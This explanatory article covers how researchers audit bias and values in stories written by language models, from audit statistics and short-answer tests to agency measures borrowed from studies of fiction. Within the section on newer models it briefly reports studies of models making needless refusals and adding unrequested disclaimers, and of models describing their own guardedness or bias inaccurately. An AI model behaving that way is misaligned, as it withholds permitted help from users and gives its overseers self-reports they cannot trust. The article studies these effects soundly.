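# Measuring value-laden patterns in stories written by language models

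## What is a value-laden pattern, and why can one story not show it?

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write bedtime stories, classroom reading and drafts of fiction. A value-laden pattern is a regularity across many such stories in who matters, who acts, what earns a reward or what counts as a good ending. Researchers look for these patterns with audits, studies in which they generate many texts from a model and measure what recurs. Many of their tools come from earlier work on large collections of human fiction, such as film scripts and novels.

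*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a study of ageing in generated stories, gives "write a story about saving money" as an example of a request that names only a topic. The model has to supply a hero with a name, an age and some kind of household. It also has to supply a problem, such as a layoff, a broken boiler or a weakness for online shopping, and someone to solve it, perhaps the hero, a bank clerk or a nephew. The ending has to treat something as success, whether that is a full savings jar or money given to a neighbour. A model's default is what it fills in when the prompt leaves a detail open.

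### Whom a story favours and what it rewards

Suppose the model answers with a story about Rosa, who is seventy-four and runs out of money before the end of every month. Her grandson Leo installs a budgeting app on her phone, and by spring she can afford a train ticket to the sea. This story carries values in two senses. It portrays Leo as capable and Rosa as in need, and it rewards thrift.

A story's lesson and its characters' roles can change independently. If Rosa teaches Leo to budget, the lesson about thrift stays the same, but Rosa becomes the competent character. If Leo keeps his role but Rosa spends her savings on a party that the whole street remembers for years, the lesson is reversed. An audit would miss the first change if it recorded only morals, and the second if it counted only heroes and helpers.

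Values can also show in how a story is told. Narratology, the study of how narratives are built, separates the events of a story from their presentation and from the act of narrating them (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*). "Rosa learned to use the app" and "Even at her age, Rosa learned to use the app" report the same event, but the second implies that it is surprising for someone her age.

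To study the first sense, whom a story treats as important or capable, researchers use a few concepts from psychology and linguistics. Agency is the degree to which a character acts, decides and brings events about. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) scores agency from verbs and gives "The princess waited for her prince" as an example of low agency. Communion is warmth, care and connection to others, as in "Lena sat with her brother until he fell asleep." Psychologists describe the pair as "getting ahead" and "getting along", phrases that *Self-compassion*, a paper on self-esteem, repeats from earlier work. They usually contrast the two, but one character can show plenty of both, as when a woman organises her neighbours to rebuild a widow's roof.

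Power describes which of two characters a verb or scene places above the other. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", another example from Sap and colleagues, the tribunal stands above the man. If he "demanded" mercy instead, he would stand above the tribunal. A character can have high agency and still have less power than another character in the same sentence. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), a study of how online #MeToo stories portray people, gives the example "She amuses him", where she has high agency but he has more power. A model could therefore write increasingly active heroines and still place them below the people they act upon.

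Psychologists also call agency "competence" or "masculinity" and communion "warmth" or "morality", but *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* argues that these names are not all equivalent. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared bedtime stories that models wrote for daughters and for sons. Words for sociability were 14.4% rarer in the sons' stories, while words for morality were 1.7% more common. A researcher who measured communion by sociability would therefore reach a different conclusion about these stories than one who measured it by morality.

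The second sense, which conduct or outcome a story rewards, is harder to locate in particular words because readers have to infer the lesson. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which a hardworking ant refuses to share his food. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, while a more collectivist reader may conclude that those with resources should share them.

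To compare such lessons, Wu and Piper sort them with a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), who distinguishes ten basic personal values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle along two lines of conflict, with openness to change opposite conservation (order, restraint and the preservation of the past) and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, or concern for the welfare of others. On this scheme the first reading of the fable sits near achievement and the second near benevolence or universalism, so the two readers have taken opposed values from one plot. (Schwartz's "power" is a goal that a person pursues, whereas power between characters is a position in a scene.)

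### A story is one draw from a distribution

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a story begins "The doctor closed the file and", and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3, the doctor will be a man seven times in ten. Each pick affects the later ones because the model computes its probabilities from all the text so far. Two stories from the same prompt can therefore have different people, troubles and endings. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the picks favour the most likely pieces. Setting it to zero makes the output nearly the same every time, but doesn't show how often other stories would have come up.

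The stories a model might write about doctors therefore form a distribution, with some far more frequent than others. Researchers estimate this distribution from replicates, which are several stories generated from exactly the same prompt. Sojib and colleagues generated three per prompt from each model, Muthukumarana and colleagues generated five, and Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 in *Laissez-Faire Harms*.

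An invented example shows why repetition is useful. A researcher sends the prompt "Write a short story about a doctor and a patient" one hundred times. In one story, Dr Harris spots a rare infection that two colleagues had missed. In another, Dr Cole sits up all night with a frightened widow before her operation. Nobody would find much to object to in any single story. The researcher then tallies the characters across all one hundred.

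| | Doctors | Patients | All characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 | 66 | 94 |
| Men | 72 | 34 | 106 |

The story of Dr Harris could not have revealed this, because a model that wrote male and female doctors equally often would still make the doctor a man in half its stories. It would even write three men in a row one time in eight. Each story adds only a little evidence, but a hundred stories can be enough, since such a model would write 72 or more male doctors in a hundred stories less than once in ten thousand tries.

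The count also needs a baseline for comparison before anyone can call it a skew. Compared with an even split, 72 male doctors are too many, but they match the workforce of a country where 72% of doctors are men. In that case, a critic would have to argue that fiction should do something other than copy the workforce.

### Omission, subordination and stereotyping

Shieh and colleagues sort the patterns in their audit into three kinds and give a formula for two of them. Omission means a group is absent or nearly so. They measure it with a representation ratio, which is the group's share of the characters divided by its share of a comparison population. Suppose 4 of the 200 characters in the invented stories have Latino names, in a country where 20% of people are Latino. The ratio is 2% divided by 20%, or 0.1. For women it is 47% divided by 50%, or 0.94, so by this measure women are only slightly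 underrepresented.

Subordination means that a group appears mainly in dependent roles. The subordination ratio is the group's share of the subordinate characters divided by its share of the dominant ones. If patients are treated as the subordinate role, the ratio is about 2.4 for women (66% over 28%) and about 0.5 for men (34% over 72%). These stories would have seemed balanced if an audit had only counted the women and men in them.

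The real study used the same method on a much larger scale. Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five 2023 models, using prompts set in the United States that never mentioned race or gender. One prompt asked for a doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need, and others asked for a star student who mentors a struggling one. In the classroom stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times, while John was the star 5,239 times and the struggling student 3,005 times. First names indicate race only roughly (the researchers estimated that a Maria is 72% likely to be Latina), but a gap that wide does not depend on the exact figure.

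Stereotyping ties a group to fixed traits. In the invented set, for example, 40 of the 66 female patients might weep or tremble, compared with 6 of the 34 men. Shieh and colleagues found their cases by reading. In one, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in Spanish, her native language. They class this as the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, in which a character's origins explain why she needs help. Close reading catches things that a tally would miss, but nobody can read half a million stories closely. *StereoTales* (2026) uses statistics instead. It extracts the characters' attributes from about 650,000 stories by 23 models and tests which attributes occur together. It finds 1,580 distinct associations, none of which could exist in a single story.

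Such patterns may cause what researchers call representational harm. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) defines this as showing some social groups less favourably than others, by stereotyping them, demeaning them or failing to recognise that they exist. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), on how models represent communities that straddle borders, notes that the harm can arise even when no individual output is factually wrong, so checking stories one at a time for errors or insults does not find it.

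None of this establishes that the model holds a value. Schwartz describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and carry over from one situation to the next, but 72 male doctors are evidence about only one prompt. They could reflect how often male doctors appear in the training text, or something in the wording of the request. Examining the model's internal activity does not easily settle the question either. In one small model, Muthukumarana and colleagues could read the child's gender from that activity, but altering the signal had no clear effect on the stories. An audit can support the claim that the model's stories usually make the doctor a man, but showing that the model thinks doctors should be men would need other evidence, such as the same preference appearing when it gives career advice.

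### Agreement and correlation

Counting male doctors is easy, but deciding who solved the problem in a story takes judgement, so researchers usually have two or more readers code the same stories and check whether they agree. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of stories that the readers code the same way, but it can mislead badly because readers sometimes agree by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of two observers who classify patients by tossing fair coins and will agree half the time.

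Cohen's kappa removes that luck. It takes the agreement that the readers reached, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each reader uses each label, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers judge whether the doctor solves the problem in each of the hundred stories. Each says yes 95 times, and they match on 90 stories. Two readers who said yes at random 95% of the time would match on about 90.5% of the stories, so kappa is slightly below zero. Each reader found five stories in which the doctor failed, but they had none of those stories in common. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that when one label dominates, raw agreement can be high while kappa is near zero.

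Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose, but it works with any number of readers and with missing ratings, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Sap and colleagues had three people label each verb for power and agency. Pairs of labellers agreed 56% of the time on power and 51% on agency, with alphas of only 0.34 and 0.27. They rarely chose opposite extremes, and when the researchers counted a "moderate" label as a match for either extreme, agreement rose to 96% and 94%. Scores like these are unreliable for any one verb but more useful over thousands of verbs, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

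Agreement between readers cannot reveal a bias they all share. James (2026) stresses in *Counting on Consensus* that consistent readers may still be measuring the wrong thing. If every reader is instructed to label characters who listen as passive, they will agree closely but misjudge every good therapist in the collection. Validity, which is separate from agreement, is whether a measurement captures what it is named after.

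Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, rather than whether they match. It runs from −1, where one falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such tendency, to 1. A common version, Spearman's, compares only the rank order of the scores. Correlation is suited to comparing unlike scales, such as agency words per thousand and a reader's rating from one to five, where an exact match would be meaningless. It does not detect a constant offset, as James points out. If one reader rates the heroines of three stories 1, 2 and 3 for agency and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, although the readers never gave the same heroine the same score.

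## Do short-answer tests predict what a model writes at length?

Generating and coding a thousand stories takes time and money, while a model can answer a multiple-choice question in one word. Most research on bias and values in language models has therefore used short-answer tests: multiple-choice questions, ratings, sentence completions and one-line replies. Google and Anthropic have also tested their models on one of these, called BBQ, and Anthropic cited a better score as progress. If such scores predicted which characters a model would make doctors in its stories, there would be no need to audit the stories themselves.

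### How the tests work

WinoBias is a bias test of 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. One item reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The researcher asks the model whom "he" refers to and records the probabilities of "physician" and "secretary", then changes "he" to "she" and asks again. The physician is the right answer both times, so a model that gives it a higher probability after "he" is relying on a stereotype. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, uses questions such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, with a text that gives the model almost no evidence for an answer.

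Values questionnaires come from psychology. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz and colleagues designed for people, describes someone in a sentence or two, and the respondent rates how well the description fits them. One item, quoted in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), describes a person who "thinks it is important that every person in the world be treated equally". A high rating counts towards universalism. Other tests use dilemmas. In LitmusValues, which *GYROval* (2026) reviews, the model must answer "Action 1" or "Action 2" to each of 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers rank sixteen kinds of value by how often the model's choices favour each one.

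A short test would need what psychologists call predictive validity to replace an audit. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test whose scores track later job performance. For stories, the scores would need to track what the model writes.

### Gender and occupation in short and long texts

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison. The researchers took 40 occupations from WinoBias, half with mostly male workforces and half with mostly female ones. For the short test, they gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word came from a list of male words ("he", "his", "boy") or a matching list of female words. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one.

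They then gave the models three longer tasks that people plausibly give to chatbots. The prompt for the first began "Write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a", followed by the occupation. The second task was to write a user persona, a sketch of an imaginary customer that designers keep in mind when planning a product. The third was to write a short paragraph to teach pronouns to someone learning English. For each task and occupation, they generated 64 texts from each of Google's Flan-PaLM models and 30 from every other model, or at least 3,600 texts per model. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male and as female otherwise, and dropped texts with no gendered pronouns.

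They scored both formats with three metrics. Neutrality measures the average distance from an even split:

neutrality = (1/O) × Σ |p(male) − p(female)|

The sum is over all O occupations. In the short test, p(male) is the rescaled probability of a male word, and in the long tasks it is the share of male texts. Skew uses the same formula without the absolute value, so it shows whether the model leans towards men or women overall. Stereotype is the share of texts that match an occupation's real-world majority gender minus the share that go against it.

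The metrics can give different results for the same model. Suppose one model writes 90% of its carpenters as men and 90% of its nurses as women, while another writes 90% of both groups as men. Both models score 0.8 on neutrality. The first has a skew of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.8, and the second has the reverse.

The published study covers nine models, but only seven of them have scores on the short test: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four sizes of Flan-PaLM. The providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not give the researchers next-word probabilities, so those two models appear only in comparisons among the long tasks. For the other seven, these are the rank correlations between the short test and each long task:

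| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Lum and colleagues also checked how well the short test works for choosing a model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored best on the short test. It was the least biased in three of the nine long-form comparisons, which is what a random pick would be expected to achieve. Among all seven models, the one that scored best on the short test was not the least biased in any of the nine. Their 2024 preprint used WinoBias sentences instead of fragments for the stereotype metric, and there the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased in two of nine comparisons.

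With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, so the 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories could be noise or a real relationship that a bigger sample would confirm. The study gives no grounds for trusting the short test, but it does not prove the test useless either. Its authors write only that there is not yet evidence to justify such tests as proxies.

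The fragments used in the short test may be part of the problem. After "accountant is", a model will usually continue with a word like "a" or "responsible", so the score depends on the small probability left for "he" and "she". When the researchers tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each long task on the Llama 2 models, the short test's scores varied more than those of the long tasks. Even when averaged over the ten wordings, the short test's results had little correlation with the long tasks' results across occupations.

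Results on the long tasks also correlated only weakly with one another. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. Length alone therefore cannot explain why the short test failed. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write lopsided personas, so an audit of its stories may not reveal its "bias" in general.

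### Value rankings from dilemmas and from arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared whole rankings of values, a broader measure than the gender of a nurse. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas labelled with values from a set of 301. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The labels connect disclosure with honesty, courage and empathy, among others, and silence with independence and privacy.

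If a model chooses disclosure in Emma's dilemma, we can't tell from that choice alone whether honesty or courage decided it. Nair and Wang handled this with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in online team games, by treating each value as a player and each action as a team. When the model chooses an action, the ratings of all the values behind it go up and those on the other side go down. Over many dilemmas each value appears with different teammates, so the ratings can gradually show which values influence the choices. For one small model, the final ratings were 32.3 for respect, 29.1 for trust and 20.3 for avoiding conflict.

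For the long answers, the researchers told each model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then split each answer into arguments and labelled the values in them. A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments gets a position of 0.2. They averaged these positions over all the answers and flipped the sign, so values that tend to appear early rank high.

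Rankings from short-answer tests correlated only weakly with rankings from long answers across five model families. The correlation was somewhat stronger for versions further trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences than for the raw ones. Rankings from long answers also varied with the number of arguments requested. Those from ten- and twenty-argument answers agreed more with each other than with those from five-argument answers. Rankings drawn from 63 questions on public issues such as crime and automation were less stable than those drawn from everyday dilemmas.

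These long texts are arguments, not stories. The researchers explicitly told the models to put their favourite values first, so the long format is partly another way of asking a model about itself, and a model that follows the instruction badly will look inconsistent. Stories don't list values in order of preference, so readers have to infer them from who prospers and why. The models were also small, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When the researchers repeatedly sampled long answers from one of them, OLMo, the resulting rankings barely agreed with each other, so they could not consistently match any other ranking.

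### Survey questions and newer models

A model's survey answers can change for reasons unrelated to values. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. Many answers changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the option labels or replaced A, B, C and D with numbers, although larger models changed their answers less. The researchers then paired the questions with everyday situations and had the models rate possible responses. For instance, they paired a question about the importance of family with a situation in which a character's spouse proposes taking in elderly parents. The correlation between survey answers and ratings was usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

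The software settings matter as much as the wording. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 questions from the same survey to four small models and measured how far their answers fell from those of real populations. One model, Mistral, reasoned before answering. When its answers were randomly sampled, their average squared difference from those of American respondents was 0.022, about the gap between two Western countries. When the software always took the most likely next word instead, the difference rose to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the widest gap among the countries he compared. A researcher could report that Mistral's answers resemble those of Westerners or those of no real population, depending on a setting that many papers do not mention.

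Even the good match was partly misleading, because it didn't extend to the correlations between answers. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations and found that Mistral's, under the settings that gave the best average match, were further from the American pattern than any two of the human populations were from each other. Mistral's answers were also too strongly correlated.

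Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, studied longer replies from much newer models. Earlier tests may have failed because researchers borrowed questionnaires meant for humans, so he wrote 300 items about habits that chatbots have, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the results were very stable. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

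The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings of their replies was 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Human raters and a panel of model judges agreed at 0.51, so the replies did contain differences that a good questionnaire could detect.

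Some results are more encouraging. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questions were too broad. For example, "I see myself as someone who is cautious" is a poor guide to how a person will play a particular card game. They therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others' opinions, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. Broad personality questions predicted almost nothing.

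But a model in that set-up can see its own earlier answers and may just be staying consistent with them. In separate conversations, the link held for some tasks but collapsed elsewhere, most sharply on the task that measured giving in to others. The researchers also tested implicit bias by having the model sort words into social categories. Here the relationship was negative (−0.59), meaning that the more firmly a model had said it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. The sorting itself hardly changed from one conversation to the next, which suggests that measuring bias directly is more reliable than asking the model about it.

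Zhang and colleagues tested how ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, prioritise conflicting values. They compared each model's profile on the Portrait Values Questionnaire with its answers to 1,440 questions that set two values against each other, such as whether an upstream country should build a dam that would give it regional dominance but ruin its neighbours' rivers. When the models had to make these trade-offs, benevolence and tradition rose in priority in all ten and universalism fell in eight. The questionnaire therefore ranked the values wrongly, but its errors tended to be in the same direction across models, so a researcher who knew the usual error could perhaps correct for it.

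The same models readily changed their priorities when assigned a role. When asked to argue as a security official or as a civil-rights activist, they moved towards the assigned side for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. A story prompt also supplies roles and a situation, so it may change a model's priorities in a similar way. But even when the researchers invited criticism of a value, all ten models still treated self-direction and universalism favourably or neutrally.

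The strongest evidence that models have steady tendencies comes from very large samples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries based on the World Values Survey to each of 106 models. Individual answers varied, but each model's answers clustered around a centre, and 11 of the 21 models they examined most closely varied less than the respondents of any country. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks and then had to carry out the ones they picked, and all twenty preferred similar tasks. But consistency within one format is little evidence that a tendency carries over to another. The models Contreras tested were very consistent on the questionnaire, but their answers to it still failed to predict their replies.

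### How much of this evidence concerns stories

Of these comparisons, only the one by Lum and colleagues compared short answers with stories, and it recorded only which gender had most of the pronouns in each story. None examined whether a model that rates benevolence highly also writes endings in which generosity is rewarded. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that the "behaviour" in earlier comparisons often consisted of tasks that still looked much like questionnaires. Some researchers who do work with stories criticise the design of short-answer tests. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) argues that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank tests miss associations that emerge in free writing. Giskard, the company behind StereoTales, objects that BBQ and similar tests measure what models say when asked about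 stereotypes rather than what they write unprompted. Both criticisms are plausible, but neither is a measured correlation between short answers and stories.

Anyone who wants to use a short test instead of measuring stories directly has to show that it predicts what the stories contain. Attempts to show this for several kinds of longer text have mostly failed, but the evidence on fiction comes from only seven models, which are now several generations old. A proper study would run a bias test, a values questionnaire and a story audit on the same current models. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

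## How do researchers measure agency, description and roles in human fiction?

To audit stories, researchers have to turn prose into something a computer can count. The tools they borrow from the study of human fiction nearly all start with the same chain of steps, which this invented story is short enough to illustrate:

> Mira Lund waited for Tom at the harbour gate. She implored him for a place in his boat. The ferryman beckoned her aboard. Mira obeyed him at once. She amused him with stories all the way across the bay.

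### From sentences to a list of actions

The first step is to find the characters. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) did this with BookNLP, a program for processing novels. BookNLP finds names and groups those that belong to the same person, so "Mira Lund" and "Mira" become a single character. Coreference resolution then matches pronouns and descriptions to characters. In this story, "she" and "her" are Mira, while "him" and "his" are Tom. A human reader also understands that the ferryman is Tom, although no sentence states it.

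Software often fails to match names and descriptions to the right characters. The version of BookNLP that Underwood and colleagues used found characters only by their proper names, so it overlooked anyone known just as "the footman". It could split one person into two when a nickname was unusual, as with Pip, whose full name is Philip Pirrip. It could also merge two people into one, because a name like "Miss Bennet" can belong to different people at different points in a novel. Other programs have done much worse on other kinds of text. In *Contextual Affective Analysis*, the researchers read ten news articles and found 28 people and organisations that came up at least three times, but their software found only four of them.

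Next, BookNLP uses pronouns, titles such as "Mrs" and first names to infer each character's grammatical gender, meaning how the text refers to the character. When it labelled a character as a woman, it was right 94.7% of the time, and it found 83.1% of the women. For men, the figures were 91.3% and 85.7%. Underwood and colleagues left out first-person narrators because the program can't infer gender from "I".

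The last step is to parse each sentence, which means marking its subject, verb and object. In *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, Stuhler (2024) wrote rules that turn these parses into a record of who does what to whom. The rules cover simple sentences such as "A kisses B" as well as "A talks to B", "A gives B a book" and "A starts to kiss B". They also reverse passive sentences, so "B is kissed by A" counts as an action by A.

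Under these rules, the invented story contains five actions. Mira waits for Tom, implores him, obeys him and amuses him, and Tom beckons Mira. If the software fails to link "the ferryman" to Tom, it records no actions by Tom.

### Agency by syntax

Stuhler defines agency by grammar alone. In any action between two characters, the one who acts has agency and the one acted upon does not. For a man and a woman in the same book, he takes the share of the actions that the man directs at the woman and subtracts the share that she directs at him:

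male agency surplus = 100 × (his actions towards her − her actions towards him) / (all actions between them)

The score runs from −100, where only the woman acts, to 100, where only the man does. Mira and Tom score 100 × (1 − 4) / 5, or −60. Stuhler's own example, from Virginia Woolf's *The Years*, also scores −60, because Eleanor performs eight of the ten actions between her and her brother Martin.

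He applied the measure to 87,531 works of fiction published between 1850 and 2010. The works come from American university libraries, so they lean towards what educated readers bought. He kept only pairs of characters who exchanged at least five actions, which left 568,302 pairs of a man and a woman, averaging 14.8 actions per pair.

In the average book, men performed 53.6% of the actions in these pairs and women 46.4%. A reader of any one novel would probably not notice this gap of 7.2 percentage points. Software errors make the measured gap smaller, and Stuhler estimates that the true gap may be up to 0.8 points wider.

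The gap nearly halved over the period. It narrowed in the second half of the nineteenth century and then widened again. In the twentieth century, women had the least agency in the 1950s and 1960s. From the 1970s the gap shrank quickly, reaching about 5 points around 1990, and it has stayed roughly level since.

Stuhler estimated that the gap between how much men act on women and how much women act on men would shrink by only 18.7% if the man and woman in each pair were equally important characters. Importance could explain the gap if main characters act more than minor ones and more main characters are men. He measured it by how many actions a character takes part in, how far they connect otherwise separate groups of characters, and how central they are to the book's whole social network.

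Another explanation for the gap is that men wrote about two-thirds of the books. Male authors produced a larger gap than female authors, around three times as large in some periods, but women also gave their male characters more agency. Writers who appear on lists of recommended feminist authors came close to parity, with an average gap of 0.6 points, though they varied so much that the difference was barely statistically significant.

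The measure uses only grammar, so it treats "A believes B" and "A loves B" as actions, just like "A pushes B". Stuhler defends this by arguing that such verbs show whose perspective a narrative takes. But it also means that Mira scores as by far the more active character in a story where she waits, begs and obeys.

### Agency and power by verb

Connotation frames record what a verb implies about its subject and object, in an attempt to capture what the syntax doesn't show. Sap and colleagues had people label about 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power. The labellers saw each verb with placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that names could not suggest a man or a woman. Researchers usually turn the labels into scores from +1 (high agency, or power over the object) through 0 to −1 and average them over all the verbs attached to a character.

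The table scores the invented story both ways, using verb labels that Sap and colleagues and *Contextual Affective Analysis* give in their examples.

| Action | By syntax | By verb list |
|---|---|---|
| Mira waited for Tom | Mira acts | Mira has low agency |
| Mira implored Tom | Mira acts | Tom has more power |
| Tom beckoned Mira | Tom acts | Tom has more power |
| Mira obeyed Tom | Mira acts | Mira has low agency |
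| Mira amused Tom | Mira acts | Mira has high agency, Tom has more power |

Mira performs 80% of the actions according to the syntactic method. Her agency score from the verb list averages −0.33 over the three verbs here that have an agency label (two low, one high). Her power score is −1, the lowest possible, because all three verbs with a power label put Tom above her. The methods differ most on "waited" and "obeyed", since Mira is the grammatical agent of both verbs but both describe passive behavior. Most readers would probably find the verb-list scores more accurate.

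Suppose the story ended instead with "At dawn she stole the boat." Mira now drives the plot. Stuhler's measure would ignore her action because a boat is not a character, but a verb list can count it. Stuhler acknowledges that his measure leaves out this form of agency, a character's ability to drive their own storyline.

Yet Stuhler got very similar results when he repeated his analysis with two measures that weighted each verb by an agency score, probably because low-agency verbs such as "wait" and "obey" are exceptions. In the list by Sap and colleagues, 78.1% of verbs are labeled high-agency and only 10.6% low-agency, so the subject of a verb is usually credited with agency whether or not the verbs are weighted. The exceptions may matter little across tens of thousands of novels, but they could matter a great deal in a set of generated stories that all repeat one formula, such as a grandmother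 who waits, worries and thanks.

Sap and colleagues applied their verb list to 772 film scripts, in which 34.6% of the characters were women. They controlled for how much each character spoke, then tested how the verbs in the scripts' descriptions related to gender. A one-standard-deviation rise in high-agency verbs multiplied the odds that the character was a man by about 2.6, and the same rise in verbs that give the subject power multiplied them by about 1.6. For low-agency verbs, it multiplied the odds that the character was a woman by about 1.3. In the dialogue, men gave more commands and women hedged more.

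The researchers also compared their scores with the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. *Frozen* and the 1950 *Cinderella* both pass. But when the researchers scored plot summaries of the two films, only Elsa had high agency and high power, while Anna and Cinderella scored much lower on both.

### One verb, several meanings

A fixed list gives a verb the same score wherever it appears, but *Contextual Affective Analysis* argues that a verb's connotations depend on the rest of the sentence. "The hero deserves appellation" and "The boy deserves punishment" share a verb but leave opposite impressions of their subjects. "Push" also means something different when a woman pushes a man away than when a movement pushes society to find the right words.

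To see how often context changes a verb's connotations, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, had people label 300 common English verbs for power and agency, each in three phrases from news articles. They then averaged the labels into one score per verb. That score differed from the label for the individual phrase 29.2% of the time for power and 31.1% for agency. Near-synonyms can also give different impressions of the same event. The English Wikipedia said that Alan Turing "accepted" hormone injections after his conviction for being gay, a verb that suggests he had little control, while the Spanish edition used a verb meaning "chose".

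*Contextual Affective Analysis* instead scores each occurrence of a verb separately. A language model called ELMo turns every occurrence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The researchers averaged these lists for each verb in the existing lexicon and trained a classifier to predict the verb's label from the average. They then applied the classifier to single occurrences, so "push" could get different scores in different sentences. The classifier could also score verbs missing from the lexicon, which made up more than 70% of the verbs in their news articles.

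The researchers tested the method on articles about the comedian Aziz Ansari. Two people ranked the people and institutions in the articles by how powerful each seemed, and the researchers checked whether the software picked the more powerful of each pair. The contextual scores were right 71.4% of the time and the fixed list 57.1%. Choosing whichever name appeared more often did slightly better than the fixed list, at 59.1%. But the test had only 49 pairs, so the contextual method got just seven more right than the fixed list. The result is some evidence that context helps and a clear reason to be cautious about using fixed lists on small samples.

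Fixed word lists are still popular, partly because they are easy to use. A program called Riveter automates every step, from finding the characters to averaging their power and agency scores. Neugarten applied it to retellings of a Greek myth in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) used it in *Framing War Across Languages* to compare how 20 language editions of Wikipedia portray the sides in 158 wars. Audits of generated stories also still count words from lists, as Muthukumarana and colleagues do for agency and communion. Researchers need to test separately whether the totals match what human readers see.

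### Description

A word list covers only what its makers thought to include. Underwood and colleagues instead tested how well a computer could guess a character's gender from the words attached to that character, whatever those words were. If the guesses are accurate, writers must be describing men and women differently.

The researchers worked with about 104,000 works of fiction, most of them published between 1780 and 2007. For each character, BookNLP collected the verbs they performed, the verbs others performed on them, the adjectives that described them and the nouns they possessed, such as "her spirits". The researchers removed names and other words that reveal gender, such as "girlhood" and "husband". They then trained statistical models on some of the characters and used them to predict the gender of others. Each model covered 800 men and 800 women from one period, so random guessing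 would have been right half the time. The typical character had only about 54 recorded words.

The models predicted characters' gender correctly about 76% of the time for fiction from the mid-nineteenth century and about 66% of the time for fiction from the early twenty-first. Similar models that predicted the author's gender from the description of a single character had a median accuracy of 57.4%. Modern fiction therefore still marks characters' gender fairly clearly, but a good deal less than Victorian fiction did.

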